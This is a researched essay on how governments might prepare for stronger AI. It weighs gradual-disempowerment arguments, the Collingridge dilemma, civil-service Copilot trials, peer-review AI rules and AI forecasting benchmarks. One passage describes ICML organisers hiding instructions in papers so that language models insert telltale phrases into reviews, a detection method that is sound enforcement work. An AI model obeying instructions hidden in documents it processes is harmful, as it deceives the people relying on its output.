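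David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that ordinary competition could produce a race to the bottom even if each person's AI was perfectly loyal to them. He and Davidson disagree largely about how hard firms and states will have to compete. Davidson thinks that regulation and a small number of leading developers would keep competition manageable, and complains that the paper gives few concrete cases in which competitive pressure would be strong enough to cause disaster.

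Another reply is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People respond to what they think a technology means for them, sometimes before it has had much effect, just as bank customers who expect a failure can cause one by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI might therefore produce organised opposition, and the conflict could change events well before people lost their influence.

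Jedlička's objection is strongest for earlier AI. Strikes, tax revolts and elections work while governments and firms need people, which Kulveit and colleagues say is mostly still the case. If early deployment frightens or angers people while they have this leverage, it could strengthen public control of stronger AI. If people grow comfortable with AI and object only later, they will have less leverage.

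Davidson adds that gradual harm leaves time to understand a problem and respond, possibly with the help of better AI. This assumes that institutions can still change course once the harm is visible.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms, workers and laws have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This complicates the evidence dilemma of how much proof to wait for, because waiting also makes it harder to act.

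Both sides can use the dilemma, because deployment produces knowledge and entrenchment together. Some of that knowledge requires wide use. If a fault appears once in every 10,000 uses, a pilot with 1,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, compared with about 95% for 30,000 uses. A government that kept AI in small pilots would probably miss such faults until it deployed the system widely, perhaps in a stronger version.

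Other effects depend more on time than on the number of users. A million conversations in a week can't show whether junior officials will be competent after ten years of working with AI. A small group that starts early gives nearly as much warning of these slow effects as a whole civil service would, and far fewer offices have to change back if the effects are harmful. Institutions can therefore adopt AI early without adopting it widely, though the debate often treats the two as one choice.

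AI tools can become entrenched in institutions quickly. Hartzog and Silbey describe companies offering AI tools cheaply to win customers, then pushing them further into the work of government. School boards have used AI to draft policies, and a state bar used it to write questions for its lawyer licensing exam. The software company Oracle advertises AI to local governments for tasks ranging from drafting press releases to ranking job applicants and predicting crime. Jedlička lists lock-in among the social processes likely to matter before or during AI deployment.

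Dependence on AI may also carry over to stronger models more easily than knowledge about AI does. A supplier can replace a model while keeping the same interface and contract, so the customer's dependence continues, but what the customer learned about the old model's mistakes may no longer apply. Officials do gain some lasting knowledge, such as how to run a test or write a contract, but early deployment could easily leave a government still dependent on AI after its lessons about earlier models are out of date.

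Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was to favor decisions that a society can easily correct if they prove wrong. For AI, that might mean keeping some staff who can do the work unaided, running an old system alongside the new one for a time, and writing contracts that are practical to exit. These precautions use up some of the savings that made AI attractive. An agency that takes them can learn from early deployment at much lower risk, so the dilemma applies most strongly to governments that adopt AI mainly to cut costs.

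### Sales that pay for stronger AI

Even a government that learns quickly from using early AI could be caught unprepared if sales of that AI bring stronger AI forward by more time than the experience saves. Companies are investing enough to make this a serious concern. Hartzog and Silbey cite Meta's plan, which Reuters reported in November 2025, to spend $600 billion in the United States as it expands its AI data centres. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies have an incentive to resist some regulation to protect future profits. Revenue from early AI could therefore shorten the time governments have to prepare and pay for efforts, including campaign spending, to stop them from using that time well.

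The usual reply is that the investment would come anyway. Meta, for example, earns most of its money from advertising and could pay for a great deal of AI research without selling any AI. Jedlička traces OpenAI's early funding to technology companies and entrepreneurs who had profited from the dot-com era, and notes that the Chinese state is putting vast resources into AI, partly for military purposes. None of that money depended on chatbot customers. Tools that companies sell cheaply to win customers may also bring in little profit to fund the next model, although they still entrench the supplier.

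How much the reply matters depends on why investors pay. Suppose a developer needs $100 billion for its next model and expects $30 billion from customers and $70 billion from investors. If the investors care only about what stronger AI might earn, they may cover the missing $30 billion when sales stop, and the model arrives on time. If they are investing because customers are paying, stopping sales could also cost the developer much of the $70 billion. The share of costs that customers pay directly could therefore overstate or understate the effect of deployment.

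Both kinds of investor probably exist, and their importance may change as costs rise. A rich company or a state can finance research for years on expectations alone. Private investors seem less likely to keep increasing their spending on this scale if nobody buys the results. Sales therefore probably make stronger AI arrive sooner, but by less than a simple comparison of revenue with spending would suggest.

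The effect of limiting deployment also depends on who limits it. If one company stops selling, its customers can go to a competitor, and the industry loses little revenue. An agency that refuses to buy AI gives up experience with using it and has little effect on when stronger AI arrives. A limit on sales across many countries could delay stronger AI more, but governments would need considerable capacity to agree on the limit and enforce it. They would also have to monitor how developers used unreleased models, since a company can use one to help build the next.

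## Trials of AI assistance in official and expert work

Supporters of early deployment expect officials who work with AI to gain time and experience, while critics expect them to lose skill and stop checking its output. Trials can test parts of both claims, but the largest trials with officials have mainly relied on staff estimates of time saved. These estimates are useful evidence of how much work an institution can handle, but much weaker evidence of the quality of its judgment.

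### Saved minutes in Britain and Australia

From September to December 2024, the UK government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports on the whole trial. Two of the organisations also published their own evaluations, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) and *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025). The three results partly overlap, so they are not independent of each other.

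| Trial | Licences | Who received them | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | Staff in 12 organisations | None | 26 minutes a day saved |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues | 2,535 staff without Copilot, surveyed once | 19 minutes a day saved |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | None for the main study; a few colleagues for set tasks | Time saved on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity |

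In a working day of seven and a half hours, 26 minutes is 5.8% and 19 minutes is 4.2%. If 100 people in an agency each saved 26 minutes a day, the agency would gain the equivalent of almost six more staff. The UK government, in *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, announced the result as nearly two working weeks a year for each person.

The 26-minute figure is based entirely on what staff remembered. Near the end of the trial, they chose a range for the time they saved each day, from under five minutes to over an hour. Analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Only 7,115 people replied. If the rest had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but people who like a tool are probably more willing to answer questions about it, and the analysts had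 no way to correct for this.

The Department for Work and Pensions' trial was better designed because it also surveyed staff without Copilot. The department compared how long the two groups said they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Its figure of 19 minutes is the average of the eight differences, which range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching. Somebody who did all eight tasks every day would save about 155 minutes, more than a third of the working day, yet only 30% of users thought they saved at least an hour. So the 19 minutes isn't really a daily total and can't be compared with the other trial's 26 minutes.

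The estimate also depends heavily on an adjustment for people's interest in AI. Before that adjustment, it was only 10 to 12 minutes. The department attributes the difference to enthusiasts spending longer on such tasks anyway, which hides part of the benefit in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but the department asked staff about their original interest only after they had used Copilot for months, and a good experience may have influenced their answers.

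At the Department for Business and Trade, 300 staff kept a diary of each use of Copilot for a week. The analysts counted the time as a loss if people threw the output away, or did the task only because they had the tool. This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of an hour and a half on making images into a loss of half an hour. The cross-government survey had no such correction, so its 26-minute saving may include time saved on work that nobody needed.

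Microsoft's usage data are another reason for caution about the figure of 26 minutes saved a day. The average licence holder in the department used Copilot 72 times in 63 working days, so each use would have to save about 23 minutes to reach that figure. Staff elsewhere may have used it more.

Evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and took under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for those without. In Excel, they took four and a half minutes longer and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7 for those without. Staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved time on data analysis. Writing an email with Copilot saved 12 minutes according to the diaries, but 13 seconds under observation. With so few people, differences in skill could explain these results, and a set email may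 be simpler than a real one. Even so, the gap between the diaries and the observations is large enough to make self-reported savings hard to trust.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. It had collected little data on the question, so these findings are weak evidence against a gain.

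Even real time savings may not lead to better decisions. The Government Digital Service could not establish what staff did with the time they saved. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those asked said they put it into other tasks, while some people at the Department for Business and Trade used it for training or a lunchtime walk. Time put back into work helps only if it goes to the step causing the delay. If a permit takes 30 days because the file waits four weeks for the agency's only toxicologist, halving the time it takes to write the decision letter does almost nothing for the applicant and does not improve the toxicologist's judgement. Policy staff in the cross-government trial also said that Copilot struggled when sources contained conflicting opinions, which is common when officials advise ministers.

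Australia had run a similar trial from January to June 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency coordinated it and distributed more than 5,765 Copilot licences to staff nominated by their agencies. Participants estimated that they saved around an hour a day on summarising, writing first drafts and searching. About 40% said they had moved time to higher-value work, such as planning or mentoring, while up to 7% said that Copilot added time to some activities. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* was less favourable. Almost two thirds of users there found the tool useful for basic administration, but it was of limited value for complex work, partly because of the department's security restrictions.

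Australia's Digital Transformation Agency found that around 65% of managers saw their teams become more productive, yet 61% could not confidently identify work that Copilot had produced. The second figure is the most important Australian finding for governing capacity, because a manager who can't tell which briefing came from a model can't give it extra scrutiny or enforce a rule about when staff may use one. The question measured managers' confidence, so a test with real samples might show that they are better or worse at this than they think.

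Studies based on official records don't rely on people's memories, but they need a comparison group too. In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Gomes (2026) used data from the case-tracking system of Brazil's Federal District to study two audit and discipline units whose staff had learned to use free AI tools. Average processing time fell by 18% in one unit and by half in the other. Gomes devised and taught the training and also managed both units. A new manager can change many other things in an office, so the records don't show that AI was the reason cases moved faster.

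All the Copilot trials used 2024 tools. The Department for Work and Pensions warns that newer versions may perform differently, and findings like the weakness with spreadsheets date quickly. A UK trial of coding assistants with more than 1,000 technical staff produced a higher estimate of 56 minutes saved a day, as Markson (2025) reported in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. But that trial overlapped with the Copilot trials, so its higher figure is not evidence about newer tools. Better tools would not fix the weaknesses of a survey, and much better ones could lead enthusiastic users to overestimate the benefits even more.

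### Randomised trials with officials and analysts

A study of AVA, an AI research assistant, shows why random assignment matters. AVA answers questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports and declines when it finds no support for an answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) examined its use over five months by more than 2,200 people in 116 countries, including government staff. Sustained use was associated with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved a week, but people invited at random reported no more time saved than people who were not invited.

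One of the study's tables helps explain the difference. Between the start and end of the study, the time people reported saving with AI tools fell both among those who tried AVA once and among those who came back to it. It fell less among those who came back, and this smaller fall appears as a benefit. AVA may have helped them, or people who were already getting more out of AI may have been more likely to return. The random comparison makes any real effect harder to detect, because some of those invited will have barely used the tool.

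Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, ran a small trial at the Central Bank of Ireland that measured the quality of the work as well as its speed. The 143 participants chose to work on either documents or data and first did a test without AI. The researchers then gave about half of them, chosen at random, a tool built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

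Staff working on documents answered questions about an insurer's solvency report, the kind of text a supervisor reads. With AI they scored 17% higher and took 33 minutes instead of 50. Staff working on data analysed a large set of insurance figures. With AI they scored 12% lower, 32.3 out of 40 against 36.5, and were no faster. Both tasks were part of the same experiment at one institution and used the same underlying model. An agency that had tested only document reading would have concluded that it should give the tool to everyone.

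In the documents task, AI users did well when the answer was in one section of the report and less well when they had to piece it together from several. Regulators often have to piece information together in this way, because a firm in trouble is unlikely to put all the warning signs in one place.

*Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the US Federal Reserve, tested AI on a task even closer to a regulator's routine work. An earlier team had gone through thousands of pages of disclosures by the world's most important banks to record their policies, commitments and exposures. Botti and colleagues had three financial analysts repeat part of this work, answering 30 questions about each of nine European banks. Their tool searched a bank's documents for relevant passages and passed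 these to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, which wrote an answer. The researchers counted an analyst's answer as correct if it matched the earlier team's final answer.

The study compared three ways of working. Analysts searched the documents by hand for a random half of the questions and had to accept the AI tool's first answer for the other half. At least two weeks later, they returned to the questions they had done with AI and could ask the tool further questions or open the documents themselves.

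| Way of working | Average minutes per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.0 | 52.9% |
| Accepting the tool's first answer | 0.3 as reported, more likely 0.5 to 0.7 | 58.9% |
| Using the tool with judgement | 1.2 | 65.9% |

The 0.3 minutes must be a mistake, because the study recorded every time under a minute as half a minute. The analysts' individual averages, from 0.5 to 0.7 minutes, are more believable, and by those figures the tool still made them roughly seven times faster. Only the accuracy gain from using the tool with judgement was statistically significant. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the analysts were seeing those questions for the second time.

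The tool helped least on the most complex questions. Analysts got 34.5% right by hand, 33.3% when they accepted the tool's first answer and 40.7% when they used it with judgement. Even 40.7% is poor for a first pass, so an agency would still need the slow stage in which colleagues review each other's answers.

How people used the tool seems to have mattered as much as whether they had it. The analyst who knew most about AI went from 33% correct by hand to 75% with the tool, while the one who knew most about banking and least about AI fell from 73% to 67%. Botti and colleagues stress that three people are far too few to generalise from. If the pattern holds more widely, an agency that gives staff licences without training could get better work from those who know AI well and slightly worse work from its best specialists.

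*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar split in a much larger randomised experiment outside government, with customer-service workers on Alibaba's shopping platform. Access to an AI assistant made them faster and raised customers' ratings, but they did not resolve problems any better by the study's objective measure. The weakest workers gained most, while the best got lower ratings and resolved fewer problems. Handling complaints is very different from supervising banks, so the trial supports the pattern only loosely, but it does show that satisfaction can rise without better results.

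The largest randomised trial with officials took place in Pakistan's courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT and divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second received AI with only a general course on technology and law, and the third received the course alone. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and had 2.26 million cases pending at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

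Judges who were trained on the tool itself were more likely to start using it, used it more and kept using it for longer. The researchers conclude that AI can raise productivity in public services, but that the gains may depend on training that directs people to suitable tasks. This conclusion agrees with the bank study and is based on far more people. But the researchers enrolled many of the judges in 2024, so even this trial began in the same period as the British ones.

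Clearing cases faster is valuable in a court system where people wait years. John Zeleznikow, a law and technology professor quoted in Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), thinks the trial achieved speed but left it unclear whether the quality of justice improved. About a fifth of the judges' prompts asked the tool to do a substantial part of their job, such as choosing the best decision or writing the legal reasoning, though training reduced that share.

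### A ban and a permission at a scientific conference

Like regulators, reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) read long technical documents, judge whether their claims hold up and advise a committee that makes a binding decision. ICML received more than 24,000 papers in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment there on rules for AI use. Reviewers could choose much newer tools than those in the Copilot trials.

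Reviewers worked under one of two policies. The strict policy banned language models. The looser policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers randomly assigned the strict policy to 10% of the papers whose authors accepted either one. They also randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who had no preference, and compared reviews of the same paper.

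The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The committee accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the strict policy and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers who supervised them rated them very slightly higher, perhaps partly because longer reviews look more thorough. The difference in ratings disappeared in the comparison of reviews of the same paper.

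This is reassuring for an institution that wants to permit limited help from AI, but it doesn't show that AI leaves expert judgement unchanged. The experiment randomised only the rules, and many reviewers broke them. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a prohibited use. AI-text detection software classed only 48% of a sample of reviews under the ban as written by a human, against 35% under the looser policy. Such software makes mistakes, but the small gap suggests that the two groups' behaviour differed less than their rules did.

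In the comparison of reviews of the same paper, the policy could have changed the average score by up to about 0.07 points in either direction. The effect of AI use itself could be larger, because only some reviewers changed their behaviour in response to the policy. If 69% did, as the survey implies, a rough calculation suggests that AI use probably shifted scores by no more than about 0.1 points. If only 13% did, as the detection software implies, a shift of half a point is still possible, which on a scale from 1 to 6 could decide whether a borderline paper is accepted.

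The experiment is stronger evidence about enforcement. The organisers hid instructions in the papers telling language models to insert two unusual phrases into any review they wrote. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of their submissions. But the check flagged only about 1.5% of reviews covered by the ban, far below the rate of use that reviewers admitted. It detected only people who gave the file to a model and left the phrases in their review. Few institutions know more about AI than ICML or can threaten their experts with a harsher penalty. A ministry that bans AI from certain decisions should expect at least as much trouble, especially if its managers, like those in Australia, can't recognise the output.

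The problem extends beyond scientists. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. Officials in a government that restricts AI may therefore already be using it, without the training or records that would let the government learn from the experience.

### Weaker checking and lost skill

Automation bias and deskilling are among the losses that critics of early deployment fear most, but there is less evidence on whether AI causes them in officials than on how much time it saves. The experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data, described earlier, measured automation bias by counting the AI mistakes that people left uncorrected. Applying the result to tax inspectors or bank supervisors is an inference. Officials may be less prone to the bias because they usually know their subject better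 than people hired to label data and may have to answer for mistakes, but they are also busier and may trust a tool that their employer chose.

The trials with officials give mixed hints about automation bias. In the bank study, analysts who were free to check the documents did so for 24% of easy questions and 38% or more of harder ones, which is a sensible way to divide their time. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diary keepers noticed Copilot presenting something false as fact and 43% said they never had. Some of the 43% probably used it only for simple jobs such as rewording emails, while others may have missed the errors, and the department could not tell which. The Pakistani judges who asked JudgeGPT for a decision were delegating, but this is automation bias only if they accepted an answer they would have rejected after proper thought.

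A direct test would plant the same errors in a model's draft and a colleague's draft, then count how many errors officials catch in each. The colleague's draft is an essential comparison because people also miss many errors when no AI is involved. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. If officials miss nine in ten errors in both drafts, the problem is weak checking in general, and keeping AI out of the office would not solve it.

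Deskilling is harder to study because researchers have to take the tool away again. The clearest measured loss is still the before-and-after drop among the clinicians mentioned at the start, who were looking for tumours during colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera). Their skill is much easier to measure than a trade negotiator's or a competition lawyer's, because a doctor either finds a growth or doesn't.

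Some newer work also tests people without the tool. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites a paper by Liu, Christian and colleagues whose title is its finding, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. If AI makes people give up sooner when they have to work without it, that could hurt trainees more than experienced staff, because people learn a profession largely by struggling with problems slightly too hard for them. Applying this to a civil servant's whole career is again an inference.

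The official trials did not test whether using AI erodes staff's skills. Participants in Australia worried that they would become worse at summarising and writing and would lack deep knowledge of their subjects, but the Digital Transformation Agency recorded this as a concern and did not measure whether it happened. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested staff without AI before their experiment but not afterwards, though a single session with a tool is too short to erode anyone's ability. A more useful trial would give half of a department AI for a year, then have everyone do the same tasks without it.

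Such a test should distinguish worse performance with the tool from lost skill, because the remedies differ. The Irish staff whose data analysis suffered still knew how to analyse data, but they were using a tool that was bad at it. They would presumably have recovered as soon as they went back to Excel. The same is probably true of the banking specialist who did slightly worse with AI. In the Alibaba experiment, the results did not suggest that the best workers were relying on the tool too much. Better tools or training could fix losses of this kind fairly quickly. Lost skill takes practice to regain, and people who never learned the skill need a teacher who still has it.

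An agency can also lose expertise by letting its experts go, as critics of early deployment warn. In the Irish documents task, the staff who gained most from AI had scored in the lower half on the first test. A manager who saw that result could decide to stop replacing the best readers of solvency reports when they retire. Copilot trials of three to six months were too short to detect this loss, which would happen through years of hiring decisions.

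## Tests of AI forecasting and its use by governments

The trials with officials measured speed better than judgement, partly because it is hard to tell whether a briefing was wise. Forecasts are easier to judge because the outcome is eventually known. Good forecasts could also ease the evidence dilemma by giving a government reasons to act before harm is visible. AI systems now forecast many kinds of event about as well as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence that governments act on forecasts, or that AI systems' skill extends to the questions stronger AI raises.

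### Scoring a forecast

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts often disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Asking experts for probabilities on questions with clear answers, then scoring their forecasts, is one way to find out which experts deserve attention.

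The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the difference rewards honesty. If the bill's chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% to sound decisive can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for answering 50%.

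A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, because almost anyone can score well on easy ones. The forecasting website Metaculus therefore compares two sides on the same questions with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, a side's score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the other side gave. If professionals gave the true outcome 80% and AI gave it 65%, the AI's score is 100 × ln(0.65/0.80), or about −21. Zero means that they did equally well. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, so a side that gave the true outcome 5% when the other side gave it 50% would score about −230.

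### AI against professional forecasters

Metaculus has run six seasons in which a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots, AI programs that research a question and submit a forecast on their own. Each team's answer to a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their scores on questions the professionals didn't answer, so that it doesn't favour bots that were lucky on the questions both teams answered. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had two days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had two hours.

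| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. At −0.26, the figure is 99.7%. The summer result was a statistical tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the gap, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much through luck about 94% of the time.

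Nearly all the improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions that spring, but the bots often won by larger margins. According to Metaculus, the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from almost five points in the professionals' favour to more than two in the bots'. The bots have clearly closed much of the gap, but 99 questions are too few to show which group is slightly ahead.

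The best individual human forecasters also lost ground. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, but in summer only four did. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Another AI came second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

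The Cup has only about 50 questions a season, so luck matters a great deal. One bot that finished in the top ten in spring was 40th partway through the summer. Still, the results have persuaded some sceptics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim of a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, but the tournament results support him.

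An agency that wants these forecasts needs to choose its supplier carefully, because Wilson's combined team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. To tell good suppliers from bad ones, the agency would need a record of how each did on settled questions, which is a reason to start collecting forecasts early. Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so the choice of supplier may soon matter less.

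A tie between teams is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI forecasting. Their prediction would be wrong if the bots kept improving and won clearly over several seasons.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test, ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters still beat every model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind.

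Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI matched superforecasters on the data questions in May, and in July Cassi's system ranked above them on the market questions. The institute considers the market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events.

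If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. That makes parity believable but doesn't prove it. The institute said the results fitted parity better than AI superiority, but could change as more questions were settled. It also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

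In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects mainly that ForecastBench compares constantly improving machines with human forecasts from two years ago. It adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and randomised research has found that teams do better than individuals.

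This criticism of ForecastBench is fair, but it can't explain the wider result, because Metaculus's professionals worked as a team on current questions and still only tied with the bots in 2026. Good Judgment cited those professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true in the first half of 2025 but not in either 2026 season.

A more serious problem for governments is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price on market questions. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 would be a perfect match. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

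Dominus also looked at basic models that answered the same questions with and without the price. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Few of a regulator's questions have a market price. For example, there is no active market on how likely a particular model is to help somebody attack a power grid. The basic models in this experiment lacked the search tools of the best systems, so the results don't show that the best systems would fail without a market price. They do mean that ForecastBench's headline result can't show that those systems would succeed. A more useful test would use questions from officials and withhold any market prices. Good Judgment has proposed a contest with questions from decision-makers, though it would gain business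 if human forecasters did well.

### The questions that stronger AI raises

In spring 2026, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Both questions had clear answers within months. Regulators face some similar questions, such as whether a developer will release a new model before a safety institute has finished testing the last one. Reliable forecasts could help them decide when to hire staff or book computing time.

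AI makes such forecasts far cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system answered in five minutes for $8 and cited 212 sources. A human team might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. The system gave a probability of 7%, compared with 8.8% from Preseen's system and 5–10% from a human superforecaster. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040.

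Rare disasters are harder to forecast, and it is harder to tell who forecasts them well. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many possible AI accidents a 1% chance, another gives each 3%, and the first is right. The expected difference between their Brier scores is only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004. It would take about 400 independent questions for the better forecaster to stand out clearly, four times as many as the two teams shared in a Metaculus season. In a set of 100, there is a 37% chance that no accident happens, and a forecaster who said 0% every time would then look perfect. Forecasts of an event as large as losing control of a powerful AI system could not be tested this way, because there could not be 400 cases.

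The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier work has a similar limit. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks, including those from AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Their similar accuracy on these questions is little help in deciding which group to believe about the long-term risks.

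Regulators also need to know what a policy would do before they adopt it. This requires a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts conditional forecasts first among the kinds of question on which AI's skill remains uncertain. If the government doesn't adopt the policy, nobody learns whether the forecast of its effects was right.

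Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a government usually adopts strict licensing of AI only when the danger is already high:

- In a dangerous year, it adopts licensing 80% of the time, and licensing cuts the chance of a serious accident from 30% to 20%.
- In a safe year, it adopts licensing 10% of the time, and licensing cuts the chance from 2% to 1%.

If dangerous and safe years are equally common, a perfect forecaster would put the chance of an accident at 18% if the government adopts licensing and 7% if it doesn't. A minister could easily conclude that licensing causes accidents, although it prevents some in both kinds of year. The minister could instead ask an AI what effect licensing would have, but as Alexander notes, there is no firm way to grade answers to causal questions like that.

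### Forecasts of AI itself

Forecasts of AI progress matter most for readiness, and they have recently shifted by years at a time. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately and substantially slow progress. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

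The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading lab. Updating on new evidence is good practice, but an agency that had planned around 2029 would have lost about two years of preparation time in one update, and a major law can take that long to pass. The update also depended on what was happening inside a lab, where regulators have the least information.

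Forecasters have underestimated progress in AI forecasting too. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028 and the median expert expected it by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, the institute reported that AI had likely reached parity. In July, Metaculus's forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one did. That result alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. But in every miss described here, forecasters underestimated AI, and a government that relied on typical forecasts would have prepared too late.

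Anyone using forecasts of AI should therefore plan for a range of dates. Some preparations, such as training people to test models, are worthwhile whether stronger AI arrives in 2027 or 2031. Others, such as an emergency limit on deployment, do much more harm if they come years too early, so their timing matters a great deal.

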